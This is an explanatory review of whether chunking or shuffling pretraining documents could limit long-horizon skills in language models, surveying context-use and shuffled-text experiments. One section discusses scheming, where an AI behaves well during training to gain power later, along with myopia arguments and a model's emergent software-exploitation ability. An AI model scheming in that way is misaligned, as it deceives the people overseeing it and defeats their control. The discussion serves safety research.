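# Removing structure rather than content from training data to limit what language models can do

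## What does it mean to remove structure and keep content?

Structure removal limits what a language model learns by changing the order or grouping of its training text while keeping the words. Developers worried about a dangerous ability more often use content filtering, which deletes documents, passages or tokens on a chosen subject before training. Structure removal would instead split, shuffle or rearrange documents so that the training data no longer contains relations between distant parts. The hope is that the model never acquires skills that depend on those relations, such as planning a long task or keeping a story consistent. A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published experiment that tests this as a safety measure, and no detailed proposal for one. Researchers have split and rearranged training text many times, but mostly to make training cheaper or to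 help models handle longer inputs.

### How training text reaches a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

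A language model bases each prediction directly on only the earlier tokens inside its context window, the longest run of tokens it can process at once. Text outside the window can affect a prediction only by having changed the model's parameters during training.

The usual measure of success is perplexity, where lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(each token, given the tokens before it) ).

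A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, an ability that helps predict only a few of them has little effect on it.

Documents vary in length, but training windows are usually all the same length, so developers pack documents or pieces of documents end to end. *Dataset Decomposition* (2024), a paper from a group at Apple, calls the common method "concat-and-chunk". The developer shuffles the documents, joins them into one stream with a special token between neighbours, and cuts the stream into pieces of a fixed length. That length was 2,048 tokens for Meta's Llama-1 model and 4,096 for Llama-2. The cuts don't depend on meaning, so one window may hold the end of a news story, a whole recipe and the first third of a legal judgment.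 Even a document much shorter than the window breaks in two if it lies across a boundary.

Pretraining splits any book longer than the training window into pieces. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, the independent researcher Freeburg (2026) counted 283,267 tokens in *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings. At a window of 8,192 tokens, which according to Freeburg most pretraining still uses, the novel becomes 35 pieces. No single piece contains both Ishmael's first night at the inn and the sinking of the ship. Even a window of 128,000 tokens would split the book in three. Ordinary pretraining therefore already removes some structure from long books as a side effect of packing text into windows. The safety idea is to remove more structure deliberately.

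### Five ways to rearrange a document

Several operations go by names like "chunking" or "shuffling", and they destroy very different things. A short recipe makes the differences visible:

1. Set aside a cup of the flour.
2. Mix the rest with water and yeast.
3. Knead the dough for ten minutes.
4. Let it rise until it doubles.
5. Dust the board with the reserved flour.
6. Shape the loaf and bake it.

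A model could learn some things from a single step of the recipe (kneading takes ten minutes) and others from neighbouring steps (mixing comes before kneading). The link from step 1 to step 5 is a small piece of planning, since the cook sets flour aside in step 1 for a purpose that appears only in step 5. Suppose the recipe runs to many pages and a developer cuts it into chunks, which are contiguous pieces of a chosen length, in this case two steps each.

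| Operation | What a training window holds | Inside a step | Between neighbouring steps | From step 1 to step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks in separate windows | 1–2 in one window, 3–4 in another, 5–6 in a third | Kept | Kept inside a chunk, lost at the cuts | Lost |
| Chunks shuffled within one window | For example 5–6, 1–2, 3–4 | Kept | Kept inside a chunk, order unreliable across chunks | Both steps present, order unreliable |
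| Chunks interleaved with other documents, in original order | 1–2, other text, 3–4, other text, 5–6 | Kept | Kept, sometimes at a greater distance | Kept, at a greater distance |
| Sentences shuffled | For example 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2 | Kept | Both steps present, order unreliable | Both steps present, order unreliable |
| Words shuffled across the recipe | All the words in random order | Only the vocabulary remains | Only the vocabulary remains | Only the vocabulary remains |

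Shuffling leaves some information about the original order. When three chunks are shuffled at random, they land in their original order one time in six, and the chunk with step 1 still comes before the chunk with step 5 half the time. The wording also gives clues. "The reserved flour" implies an earlier step in which flour was reserved, so a model with the whole scrambled recipe in its context window may be able to infer the order. If the window holds only steps 5 and 6, the model sees the phrase but not the step it refers to.

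Shuffling words does the most damage to short-range structure, which a safety-minded developer would most want to keep. If the developer shuffles words only within each sentence, the text loses its grammar but keeps its sequence of steps, which is close to the opposite of the intended effect.

Interleaving starts with the same cuts as the removal methods, but it stretches the links between chunks over longer distances instead of removing them. *LongSkywork* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used it to teach models to handle long inputs. If document A consists of chunks A1, A2 and A3, and document B of B1, B2 and B3, the training sample runs A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. B1 now separates A1 from A2, so the model has to use more distant text to predict A2 well. After 500 training steps on 64,000-token samples, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.514 on a retrieval test when each document had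 been split in two and interleaved, compared with 0.338 when the documents were joined end to end.

In *Untie the Knots*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cut documents at random points and shuffled chunks from many documents together within one window of 128,000 tokens. One version kept each document's chunks in order, and another did not. They also put markers at the cuts and trained the model to list each document's chunks in the right sequence. Long-context scores rose for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, but because of this added training, the shuffling alone does not account for the increase.

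Cutting a document into chunks removes little structure if the chunks end up in the same context window. Of the five operations, only the first separates related parts, and only if the packing step never places two chunks of one document in the same window.

### How much survives a cut

For chunks in separate windows, simple arithmetic gives the share of links that survive. Take two related tokens that lie d tokens apart in a document. Cut the document into chunks of C tokens, with the position of the first cut chosen at random. The earlier token is then equally likely to occupy any of the C positions in its chunk. The later token falls in the same chunk only if at least d positions remain after the earlier one, which is true of C − d of the positions. The probability that the pair stays together is therefore

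P(same chunk) = max(0, 1 − d/C).

With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a pair 200 tokens apart survives about 90% of the time and a pair 1,500 tokens apart about 27% of the time. No pair survives at a distance of 2,048 tokens or more. Shorter chunks split more pairs at every distance below that. With chunks of 512 tokens, the pair 200 tokens apart survives only 61% of the time, so a developer who wants to remove links across a page also loses many links across a paragraph or two.

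The same formula applies to longer chains, because a chain stays in one chunk only if its first and last tokens do. In a ten-step procedure whose steps begin 300 tokens apart, the first and last steps begin 2,700 tokens apart, so no chunk of 2,048 tokens contains the start of both. The openings of two neighbouring steps still fall in the same chunk about 85% of the time. The model would therefore be trained on nearly every link between steps without seeing the whole procedure in one chunk. The main uncertainty about structure removal is whether the model could assemble the whole procedure from those links.

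Repetition weakens the cuts. If a text appears k times in the training data and each copy is cut at random, the chance that at least one copy keeps the pair together is 1 − (d/C)^k for distances below C. With five copies, the pair 1,500 tokens apart survives about 79% of the time, up from 27%. Drawing fresh cuts on every pass through the data has the same effect. Only links of C tokens or more are certain to disappear, and a summary elsewhere on the web may still state the same connection in two sentences.

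*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) reports that most of the documents in its web and code collections hold fewer than 2,048 tokens. Ordinary packing still breaks many of them. By the formula above, it splits a 1,000-token article about half the time when the window is 2,048 tokens. The paper's alternative, best-fit packing, keeps whole any document that fits in the window. For the web collection, it needed only 6,253 more training sequences than the roughly 260 million that ordinary packing produced. Developers who want better models therefore have a reason to avoid accidental cuts, and can do so with few extra sequences. Deliberate cuts at 2,048 tokens would affect only the minority of longer documents, such as books, long reports and large code files.

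### What counts as a long-horizon skill

A long-horizon skill is an ability that requires many dependent steps, or consistency over a long text or task. The term covers at least three abilities: using distant text, choosing early steps to serve a later goal, and carrying out many steps without a mistake. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, makes a related distinction between long horizons, long context and long-term memory. It treats a long horizon as a property of a task, measured by the number of sequential decisions the task requires. Long context is a property of a model, and long-term memory is a property of the whole system around it. A model with a short window can work through a task of many steps if the surrounding software, called a harness, summarises progress and feeds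 the summary back in, while a model with a very long window may keep nothing from one session to the next. This matters for structure removal because separate windows most directly affect the use of distant text, and a model that handles distant text badly might still complete a long task by working from notes.

Planning differs from execution as well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never corrects an error. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, which falls to a chosen rate s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that is right 99% of the time per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has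 the same chance of completing about 693. A small gain in a short-range skill can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks without any change in its ability to plan.

To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best open model they tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without writing out intermediate steps. Contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate, models also made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5,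 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These were all failures of execution rather than planning, and it is far from obvious that training on longer or shorter documents would change them.

Broad tests of agents tend to measure all of these abilities at once. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), Luo, Zhang and colleagues had agents discover hidden rules by experiment, such as the laws of inheritance in an invented organism with three sets of genes. Standard runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls. An agent could score badly because it forgot an early result, chose uninformative experiments or gave up too soon. If a model trained on fragments did poorly on such a test, researchers could not tell from the score alone which ability that training had weakened.

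### Why a developer might want this

One reason to look beyond content filtering is that some dangerous abilities are skills rather than facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. Skill at breaking into computers doesn't come from such a subset. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software, the model took complete control of the running program in ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in areas including code and reasoning. Developers can't remove reasoning from a corpus by filtering out a topic. But if an attack depends on carrying out a long series of connected steps, they might hope to weaken the model's ability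 to do that while leaving its knowledge of code in place.

The other reason comes from the literature on myopia, meaning short-sightedness in AI systems. This literature is mainly concerned with preventing scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The essay *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* argues that training in short episodes guards against this. An episode is the stretch of activity whose results can affect the training signal. For a text generator, it is the completion of one document. According to the essay, training never reinforces a plan whose benefits come only after the episode ends, so it gives the model no reason to form such plans. The essay puts plausible episodes at under ten hours of human-equivalent work, too short for a serious hostile act to yield a benefit, and suggests that limiting episode length may be easier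 to analyse and enforce than other kinds of myopia.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on this danger, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts part of the case. Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make a model at least somewhat more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, mainly because they give the model more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to train AI systems for long-term goals, such as a company's profit over the next year. But the report argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs in code or running brief experiments, does not require such goals. Systems with short-term goals could also help with some long projects. Someone who wants to earn a billion dollars legally within a year could repeatedly ask such a system for the next step and reward it for each good suggestion. This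 works as long as the person can recognise a good step.

Short episodes do not guarantee short-term goals. Training penalises a long-term goal only when the model gives up reward in the present to pursue it, so a model that has such a goal but still maximises its reward in each episode is not penalised. Developers also use short episodes to instil long-term concerns on purpose. As Carlsmith points out, a company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years, although the training conversation lasts minutes. Carlsmith raises other doubts, including that developers lack the control over a model's goals that the proposal requires, and that others could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* answers the first of these doubts by claiming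 that training would remove any machinery that does not help within the episode. It offers no experiment to support this claim, which does little to rule out a long-term goal that does not reduce the model's reward during training.

Removing structure affects a model's abilities, while the case for myopia is about its goals. The adviser in the billion-dollar example can plan a year ahead, but its only goal is the next reward. A model trained on fragments might be poor at long plans and still have a goal set far in the future. It would probably be a less capable schemer, which is worth something, but it would not be myopic. Carlsmith's point about practice gives the strongest link between structure removal and myopia, since training on text with fewer long chains of consequence might weaken a model's habits of thinking about the far future. Even that link is loose, because a few tokens can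 describe a long period. "She saved for thirty years to buy back the farm" takes about a dozen tokens, and a developer could cut every document into chunks of 512 tokens and leave nearly all such sentences whole.

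## How much do language models learn from the order of distant text?

Cutting up training documents can keep a model from learning a skill only if the model would have learned it from links between distant parts of the text. Several groups have measured how much those links help by scrambling or removing the earlier part of a model's context and recording how much worse it predicted the next token. Scrambling usually had a small effect on average, but an average can hide larger effects on the tokens that matter most for planning and plot.

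### Usable information

An order ablation scrambles or cuts text in a controlled way to measure what the model loses. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) ran several on English Wikipedia. They measured the loss of usable information, meaning information that a given kind of model can use to make better predictions. For example, an encrypted chapter contains all the information in the original, but a language model without the key can use almost none of it.

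The definition builds on the loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. For a stretch of earlier text X and a next token Y,

usable information = (lowest average loss on Y without X) − (lowest average loss on Y with X).

"Lowest" means the best result that any model in the chosen family can reach. O'Connor and Andreas always let the model see the most recent text, and asked how much an older stretch adds to it. Ablated information is the share of that addition that an alteration destroys:

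ablated information = (L_altered − L_intact) / (L_absent − L_intact).

Here L_intact is the average loss of a model that receives the older stretch as written, L_altered the loss of a model that receives it scrambled, and L_absent the loss of a model that doesn't receive it. A value of 0% means that scrambling did not raise the loss, and 100% means that it raised the loss as much as removing the text did.

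Each of these losses comes from a separate model, trained from scratch on text altered in the same way as the text it was tested on. If an ordinary model were tested on scrambled text instead, its loss could rise either because the scrambling destroyed useful information or because the model had never been trained on such text. Training on scrambled text gives the model a chance to adapt to it, so any remaining increase in loss is much better evidence that the information is gone.

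All the models used the architecture of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and were trained on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words from Wikipedia articles. O'Connor and Andreas altered the first 512 tokens of the context and left the later ones unchanged. Their mid-range figures cover predictions of the first 256 tokens after the altered ones, and their long-range figures cover the next 256.

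| Change to the first 512 tokens | Usable information removed, mid range | Usable information removed, long range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences, keeping each one whole | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole stretch | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle all the words across the whole stretch | 41% | 84% |
| Substitute earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling the words within each sentence, but keeping the sentences in order, removed less than 15% of the benefit of the older text at both ranges, as did deleting every word except the nouns. A model can lose the order of the sentences, or of the words within them, and still get most of that benefit. Mixing all the words together does far more damage at long range. These models seem to rely more on which words occur together in a sentence than on the order of either words or sentences.

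Replacing a stretch of text with earlier text from the same document removed every specific statement in that stretch. At long range, this kept 31% of the original text's benefit and did less harm than shuffling all the words. Much of the benefit of distant text evidently comes from its general subject, vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up from almost any part of an article.

By this measure, shuffling sentences within one training window removes little of the usable information, while putting chunks in separate windows removes all of it by definition.

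Even in total, that information is small when averaged over all tokens. O'Connor and Andreas report that lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, which is a fall in average loss of −ln(0.96), or about 0.041. If this gap is the denominator of the ratio, shuffling the sentences at long range raises average loss by 14% of 0.041, or about 0.006, and perplexity by about 0.6%. Shuffling all the words raises average loss by 84% of 0.041, or about 0.034, and perplexity by about 3.5%. These are rough estimates because the 4% is an overall figure and the exact gap differs between the two ranges.

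Changing the order of sentences also matters less in a Wikipedia article than it would in a proof or a detective novel. An article on a town can describe its railway before or after its history, and few later sentences will be harder to predict. Usable information also depends on the family of models, so a larger model with more training might learn to use sentence order in ways that these small ones could not.

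### Text thousands of tokens away

Remembering earlier events is more useful for predicting the text of novels. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer on a collection of books published before 1919. The model has 490 million parameters and a context window of 8,192 tokens, and at the time it had the best perplexity on that collection. They measured its predictions for 220,000 tokens, each near the end of a long passage, while varying how much of the passage it was given.

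Sun and colleagues found that perplexity stopped improving once the model had about 2,000 tokens of earlier text. They then shuffled up to 6,000 of the more distant tokens or replaced them with a passage from another book. Neither change had much effect on overall perplexity as long as the nearest 2,000 tokens stayed intact, and shuffling even lowered it slightly.

Unlike O'Connor and Andreas, Sun and colleagues did not retrain the model on disturbed text. Unfamiliar input would normally make its predictions worse, so the tiny effect is good evidence that this model made little use of distant order. It doesn't show that distant order is useless, because a better model might have learned to use it.

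Some tokens did benefit from distant context, though this doesn't show in the overall figure. About a tenth of the sampled tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, as a character's name might after a long absence. Perplexity on these kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. Predictions of the later pieces of split words improved up to about 5,000 tokens. After "Tro", for example, an earlier mention of "Trocadero" helps the model finish the word. Distant context helped more with novels and other continuous narratives than with magazines, textbooks and collections.

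Most of these gains look like copying, but in one case the model did slightly more than copy. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, the heading "Chapter IV" appears 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. If the loss uses the usual natural logarithms, the model's probability for the correct numeral fell by a factor of more than 22,000. The model had learned to count chapters across a distance at which its average perplexity showed no sign that it used context.

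The model did poorly on a test closer to following a story. Sun and colleagues gave it a passage and six possible continuations of 128 tokens, all from the same book, and checked whether it gave the true one the highest probability. Text more than 2,000 tokens back did not improve its accuracy, and it often gave higher probability to continuations that were obviously wrong.

### What newer models do with distant text

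Newer language models benefit from more distant text than older ones did. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, summarises the history. Older recurrent networks benefited from about 200 previous tokens and made no use of word order beyond the nearest 50. Transformers, the design behind current language models, at first stopped improving beyond 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and later beyond about 10,000. Meta's Code Llama benefited from as many as 100,000 tokens of earlier code. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) likewise found that perplexity kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. The plateau in Sun and colleagues' experiment therefore reflected the limits of models at the time rather than a fixed property of books.

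A model can benefit from more distant text without using its order. The most direct recent evidence comes from Oskin (2026). *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* examines attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their weights unchanged. Beyond a few thousand tokens, both models largely lost track of exact position and found distant passages by the words they contained. Oskin describes the distant context as "a bag of spans rather than a sequence", meaning that order survives within each span but the order of the spans matters little.

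Oskin used this to build a system that keeps the last 8,192 tokens in place and fills the more distant part of the window with sentences that share rare words with the user's request. These sentences are moved out of their original positions. On RULER, a benchmark of thirteen long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.8 at 128,000 tokens with the selected sentences, 69.9 with the whole text in its proper order, and 14.8 with only the recent text. Llama therefore needed the distant text for these tasks, but not its full sequence. Mistral-7B did worse with the selected sentences, scoring 67.8 against 75.5 at 32,000 tokens. On questions that required linking two facts, it scored 66 with the selected sentences and 91 with ordinary attention.

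Many RULER tasks involve finding planted facts, which depends little on order. The stored spans can also carry traces of the text before them, because Oskin's system computes its internal record of each sentence while that text is still in place. Shuffling sentences before training would remove those traces too. The experiment shows that a trained model can retrieve distant passages without their order, but not that order was unnecessary during training.

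When a question described the subject of the passage that answered it but shared no words with that passage, retrieval accuracy fell from 95% for nearby text to between 0% and 16% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. This held for every model Oskin measured, including one with 70 billion parameters. *MWE-ECL* (2026) found a related weakness in how models interpret familiar phrases. Models could identify distant evidence about a phrase when asked for it directly, but they sometimes still interpreted the phrase as the nearby words suggested.

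### What an average hides

These results fit two explanations. Language models may make little use of the order of distant text, in which case a developer who shuffled it would lose little general ability but would also have little reason to expect a dangerous skill to disappear. Alternatively, distant order may be crucial for a small number of tokens, but perplexity averages them with a huge number of tokens that can be predicted from the last few words.

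Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 tokens has eight suspects, and the detective names the culprit in the last chapter. A model that sees only the final page might give each suspect a probability of 1/8, while a model that has followed the clues gives the culprit 0.9. The difference in loss on that token is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.125), or about 2, which is large for a single prediction. Averaged over the whole book, it is only 0.00002 per token, which lowers perplexity by about 0.002%. That is too small a difference to show that only one of the models could solve the mystery. Later mentions of the culprit add little to it, because by then a model can copy the name from nearby text.

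Earlier research shows that perplexity can rise only slightly when a model loses almost all of its context. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) found only minor increases when models could see the last 8 or 16 tokens instead of 512, even though 16 tokens often don't cover the current sentence.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters needed only nearby text to predict the next token. They took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, hid all but the last 32 tokens of that context, and then revealed more until the model was again correct and confident. In long documents, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, 75% to 80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. When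 they compared the model's whole set of probabilities instead of only its top choice, the models needed more context, though short contexts were still usually enough under the looser of two criteria.

The sample includes only tokens that the model already predicted well. The culprit's name in a mystery, for example, would be included only if the model had predicted it well. The 75% to 80% is therefore a share of successful predictions, and the tokens that current models predict poorly may depend on distant text much more often.

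Training averages the loss over all tokens, as evaluation does. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suggest in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that models struggle with long texts partly because ordinary training gives every token equal weight. If so, most of the signal that teaches long-range skills comes from a small share of tokens. Removing structure could eliminate much of that signal while barely changing the average loss. A developer who saw almost no change in perplexity couldn't tell whether the removal had eliminated a long-range skill or had no effect.

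### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

On short texts, a model with lower perplexity usually does better at other tasks. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), this relationship is much weaker on long texts, and several groups found no correlation between perplexity and comprehension. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to averaging over all tokens and proposes LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only key tokens.

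A separate reference model selects the key tokens by predicting every token twice, once with the full context and once with only a nearby chunk. A token qualifies if it meets two conditions:

ln p(token, full context) − ln p(token, nearby chunk) is above a chosen threshold, and

ln p(token, full context) is itself above a second threshold.

The first condition selects tokens that become much easier to predict with distant text. The second excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with that text. LongPPL is the ordinary perplexity formula applied only to the tokens that meet both conditions, called key tokens. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between models' LongPPL and their scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs. The correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better. Ordinary perplexity showed no correlation with LongBench scores. Other researchers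 have since adopted LongPPL, though *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that it becomes unstable on texts with fewer than ten key tokens and skips those texts.

LongPPL is a far better test for structure removal than ordinary perplexity, but it can still miss tokens such as the culprit's name in a mystery novel. If the reference model cannot work out who the culprit is, it gives the name a low probability even with the whole book in context, and LongPPL excludes the name for that reason. LongPPL will therefore tend to favour tokens that a model can find in earlier text over those it would have to infer.

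A better score on key tokens can also come from better use of nearby text. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) checked for this when testing CST, a training method for recurrent models. Over all tokens, CST lowered the loss by less than 0.01. On the key tokens of one collection, with 32,000 tokens of context, it lowered the loss by about 0.024. When the researchers removed everything more than 4,000 tokens back, CST still lowered the loss by about 0.009, so only the other 0.015 came from better use of distant text. A similar check on government reports was inconclusive. Comparisons of models trained on intact and rearranged documents would need the same control, since rearrangement could also affect short-range prediction.

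Recent results also support the earlier point that a model can complete a long task by working from notes. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested frontier models on a broad range of long tasks while repeatedly condensing their context, and found little or no loss of accuracy. Performance on long software engineering tasks did not collapse even when the models took at most one action per context. But condensing the context requires recognising what will matter later, and the experiment did not test whether a model could learn to do that from fragments.

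## What happens to a model trained on shuffled text?

Several groups have trained models on shuffled text and then tested them on ordinary tasks. The harm depends more on whether related pieces stay in the same training window than on the shuffling itself. When they do, shuffling does little damage and sometimes helps, but models usually perform worse when the pieces land in different windows. The experiments range from shuffled words to shuffled chunks thousands of tokens long, and most used models far smaller than current ones.

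### Shuffled words

An early result made word order look almost irrelevant. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Koustuv Sinha and colleagues (not the Sinha and colleagues who studied execution) trained RoBERTa on shuffled sentences from books and English Wikipedia. RoBERTa is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. The researchers shuffled single words in one version of the data and groups of two, three or four words in others.

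They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on examples of each test in GLUE, a set of short language tests such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and scored it on those tests. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the model trained on normal text. That average leaves out a test of grammar, where word order should matter most, because its scores varied too much between runs.

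A model that received no information about word positions lost 18.6 points, far more than the model trained on shuffled text. If shuffling had destroyed all traces of order, position information should not have helped the shuffled model. To find out what that model had learned about word order, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first, using the model's internal representations of normal sentences. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 72% of the time. It reached 80% for the model trained on normal text and 50%, which is chance, for the model without positions.

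Some order survived the shuffling. Sinha's group shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Some words in short sentences also kept their original neighbours by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the tokens after splitting the words, small models learned a little about order, because short and long sentences tend to use different words. "Thank", for example, appears mostly in set phrases.

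The choice of tests had also hidden some of the damage. The shuffled model lost only 1.75 points on average on two other tests, one of reading and one of causal reasoning, but it lost 8.1 points on a group that included yes-or-no questions, word senses and ambiguous pronouns. One pronoun example is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the topic equally well, so to tell who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom. Fine-tuning on normal sentences did not fully restore this ability.

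A developer concerned with safety would have little reason to shuffle words within sentences, but the experiments with shuffled text show two ways that a test of structure removal could go wrong. Details of the data processing can preserve traces of the original order, and standard tests can fail to measure the skill that the model has lost.

### Can a larger model learn a scrambled language?

Shuffled words cause more obvious trouble for models that predict the next token. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on scrambled versions of English. They were testing a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn human languages. The training text was BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the language a child encounters. They split it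 into tokens before shuffling, which prevented the main leak of word-order information in the RoBERTa experiment.

In one scrambled language, every sentence had its own random word order. In another, all sentences of the same length followed one fixed but arbitrary order. A third moved every second token to the end of the sentence. After about 500 training steps, the models' perplexities clearly differed. Models trained on random order had the highest perplexity, followed by those trained on a fixed order for each sentence length.

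Kallini and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of scrambled text it was trained on, which makes the results for random shuffling hard to interpret. Ten different tokens can appear in 3,628,800 orders. If all of them are equally likely, even a perfect model has an average loss of at least ln(3,628,800)/10, or about 1.5 nats per token, from the order alone. High perplexity on such text is therefore partly due to the random order rather than the model. A fixed shuffling rule adds no such loss, because anyone who knows the rule can restore the original sentence. A perfect model would have the same perplexity on the scrambled version as on English, so GPT-2's difficulty with fixed orders was a failure to learn.

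Larger models fail less often. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was, in percent, on each scrambled language than on normal English.

| Order of tokens in each sentence | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
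| Every second token moved to the end | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Random order for each sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, and can master a scrambled language as long as its meaning survives. They count meaning as surviving if a model could in principle learn the scrambling rule and recover the original sentence. Random order has no rule to learn, and the gap did not close with size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it grew from 34% at 0.5 billion parameters to 39% at 14 billion. One would expect this if larger models get better at predicting English while the penalty from random order stays the same.

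The large models had an advantage, though, because Llama had already trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion before the researchers fine-tuned them on scrambled text. The experiment therefore tests whether a model already trained on English can adapt to scrambled text, not what a large model would learn if it were trained on scrambled text from the start.

The perplexities also need to be read with some caution. Qwen's perplexity on randomly ordered sentences was 3.44, which is below the minimum of about 4.5 that the calculation above gives for sentences of ten different tokens. The minimum is higher still for longer sentences. The average therefore probably includes many very short sentences or some easily predicted tokens, such as padding. Either would make the percentage gaps look smaller than they are on ordinary sentences.

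Rearranging text by a fixed rule offers developers little protection, because a capable model may learn the rule and treat the rearranged text much like the original.

### Shuffled sentences

Sentence order is closer to the kind of structure that a developer might want to remove. *BERT*, which introduced the masked language model that RoBERTa is based on, describes training on whole documents rather than shuffled sentences as critical. *SLM* (Lee, Hudson et al., 2020) tested whether BERT used sentence order by training one model on normal text and another on text with shuffled sentences. It compared them on SQuAD, a test in which a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph.

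The shuffled model did slightly better. It scored 90.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, against 89.8, on the first version of the test, and 80.5 against 79.4 on the second. Lee and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use a text's larger structure. That structure is unlikely to matter much on SQuAD, however, because the answer is usually a short phrase close to words from the question. The result also fits O'Connor and Andreas's finding that shuffling whole sentences removes little usable information.

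Shuffling sentences has a larger effect when it separates related sentences completely. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained small models with 14 million parameters on text that mostly had no continuous story or argument. One collection, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs in which the second may or may not follow from the first, and another, QQP, pairs questions that may mean the same thing. Each training input held only 128 tokens, so after the researchers shuffled the sentences across a whole collection, the two halves of a pair would almost never appear in the same input.

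They also made a third arrangement from the shuffled sentences by repeatedly adding the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the one before, without restoring the original pairs. The table shows the average GLUE score after training on each arrangement. An untrained model scored 53.2 and a model trained on books and Wikipedia scored 79.4.

| Training text | Original grouping | Random order | Similar sentences together |
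|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 78.3 | 62.8 | 76.3 |
| Discovery (neighbouring sentences from the web) | 77.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| QQP (question pairs) | 75.4 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| DBpedia (short encyclopedia entries) | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 |

Random order lowered the MNLI score by 15.5 points, and putting similar sentences side by side recovered 87% of that loss, even though it restored none of the original pairs. The model seems to have needed related sentences in the same input, but not the order in which people had written them. On Discovery and DBpedia, grouping similar sentences gave better results than the original grouping, but on QQP it gave worse results than random order.

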